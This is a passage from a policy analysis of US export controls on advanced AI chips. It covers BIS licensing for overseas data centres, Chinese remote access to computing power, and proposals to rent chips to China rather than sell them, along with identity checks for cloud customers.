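Advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil need a licence whoever the final customers are, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. American cloud companies can therefore build data centres in Malaysia more easily than Malaysian companies can. This may increase Washington's influence over how people use the chips, but it makes it harder for Malaysia to get the control it wants over its national data while using American chips.

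The wider requirement therefore conflicts with the aim of making American technology the easy choice for undecided countries. BIS also threatens import restrictions and a lower export status for countries that tolerate evasion.

Data-centre operators may also doubt that Washington's rules will stay stable. Many took on Chinese customers when BIS's published opinions allowed it. Morrison Foerster warns that the new rule contains "contestable" claims about whether some of those arrangements were legal. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which BIS must now interpret and enforce. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

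The rule probably loses Nvidia few sales while chips are scarce, because an operator that loses a Chinese customer can usually find another, and Nvidia can usually find another buyer if the operator orders less. Nvidia will lose more sales if the shortage ends. Chinese companies renting its chips abroad were also still writing code for CUDA, as Huang says he wants, without any chips entering China. If they lose that access, they have more reason to move to Huawei.

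### Renting instead of selling

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argue in an article listed by CNAS that America should rent AI chips to China rather than sell them, because selling reduces the American lead for little benefit. A proposal in AI Frontiers builds on theirs but would also let the government bar Chinese customers from renting.

Renting out chips instead of selling them makes the threat of a cut-off much stronger, because the customer would lose all its rented chips at once. The provider would also lose fairly little revenue by carrying out the threat while other customers are waiting for the same chips. Renting avoids one obstacle to selling in China, because Beijing can hold H200s at the border but finds it harder to stop its companies from using a data centre in another country.

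However, closing an account doesn't take back the computing power a customer has already used. A developer can train a model on rented chips, download its parameters and run it elsewhere. Renting therefore gives Washington more of Hirschman's influence effect than selling does, but while the rental lasts, it strengthens a Chinese developer almost as much. Egan and Heim's proposal is much better suited to running models for customers than to training models, since a company serving millions of users on rented chips can't store up that service in advance.

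Buyers outside China have different objections. A government that rents from an American operator has to trust that Washington won't cut it off or demand its data. AI Frontiers suggests local data centres for such buyers, but even these give the host government only part of the independence it would have as an owner. Monitoring is also a problem, because an operator can see how many chips a customer uses and for how long, which may reveal a large training run, but not what the model is for. Finding that out would require a closer inspection, which a bank or a defence ministry is unlikely to allow.

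A customer who rents computing power may also resell it or act for somebody else, so the name on the account may not be the real user's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington can't know how China is using compute without a "Know Your Customer" scheme, which would make cloud companies check identities much as banks do. The November rule requires something like this, but BIS describes it as a rule about overseas data centres, so it doesn't appear to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. The bill to extend export controls to remote access has passed the House but not the Senate.

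American operators should be easier to supervise than a company like Megaspeed, which also rented out computing power but was outside Washington's direct control. Under the November rule, BIS could license American operators to serve Chinese customers if they check identities and limit training, much as Egan and Heim propose. BIS could also refuse nearly every application. With Nvidia's H200 shipments to China halted, those refusals would leave smuggling as the main way for Chinese developers to get large amounts of new American computing power outside the United States.
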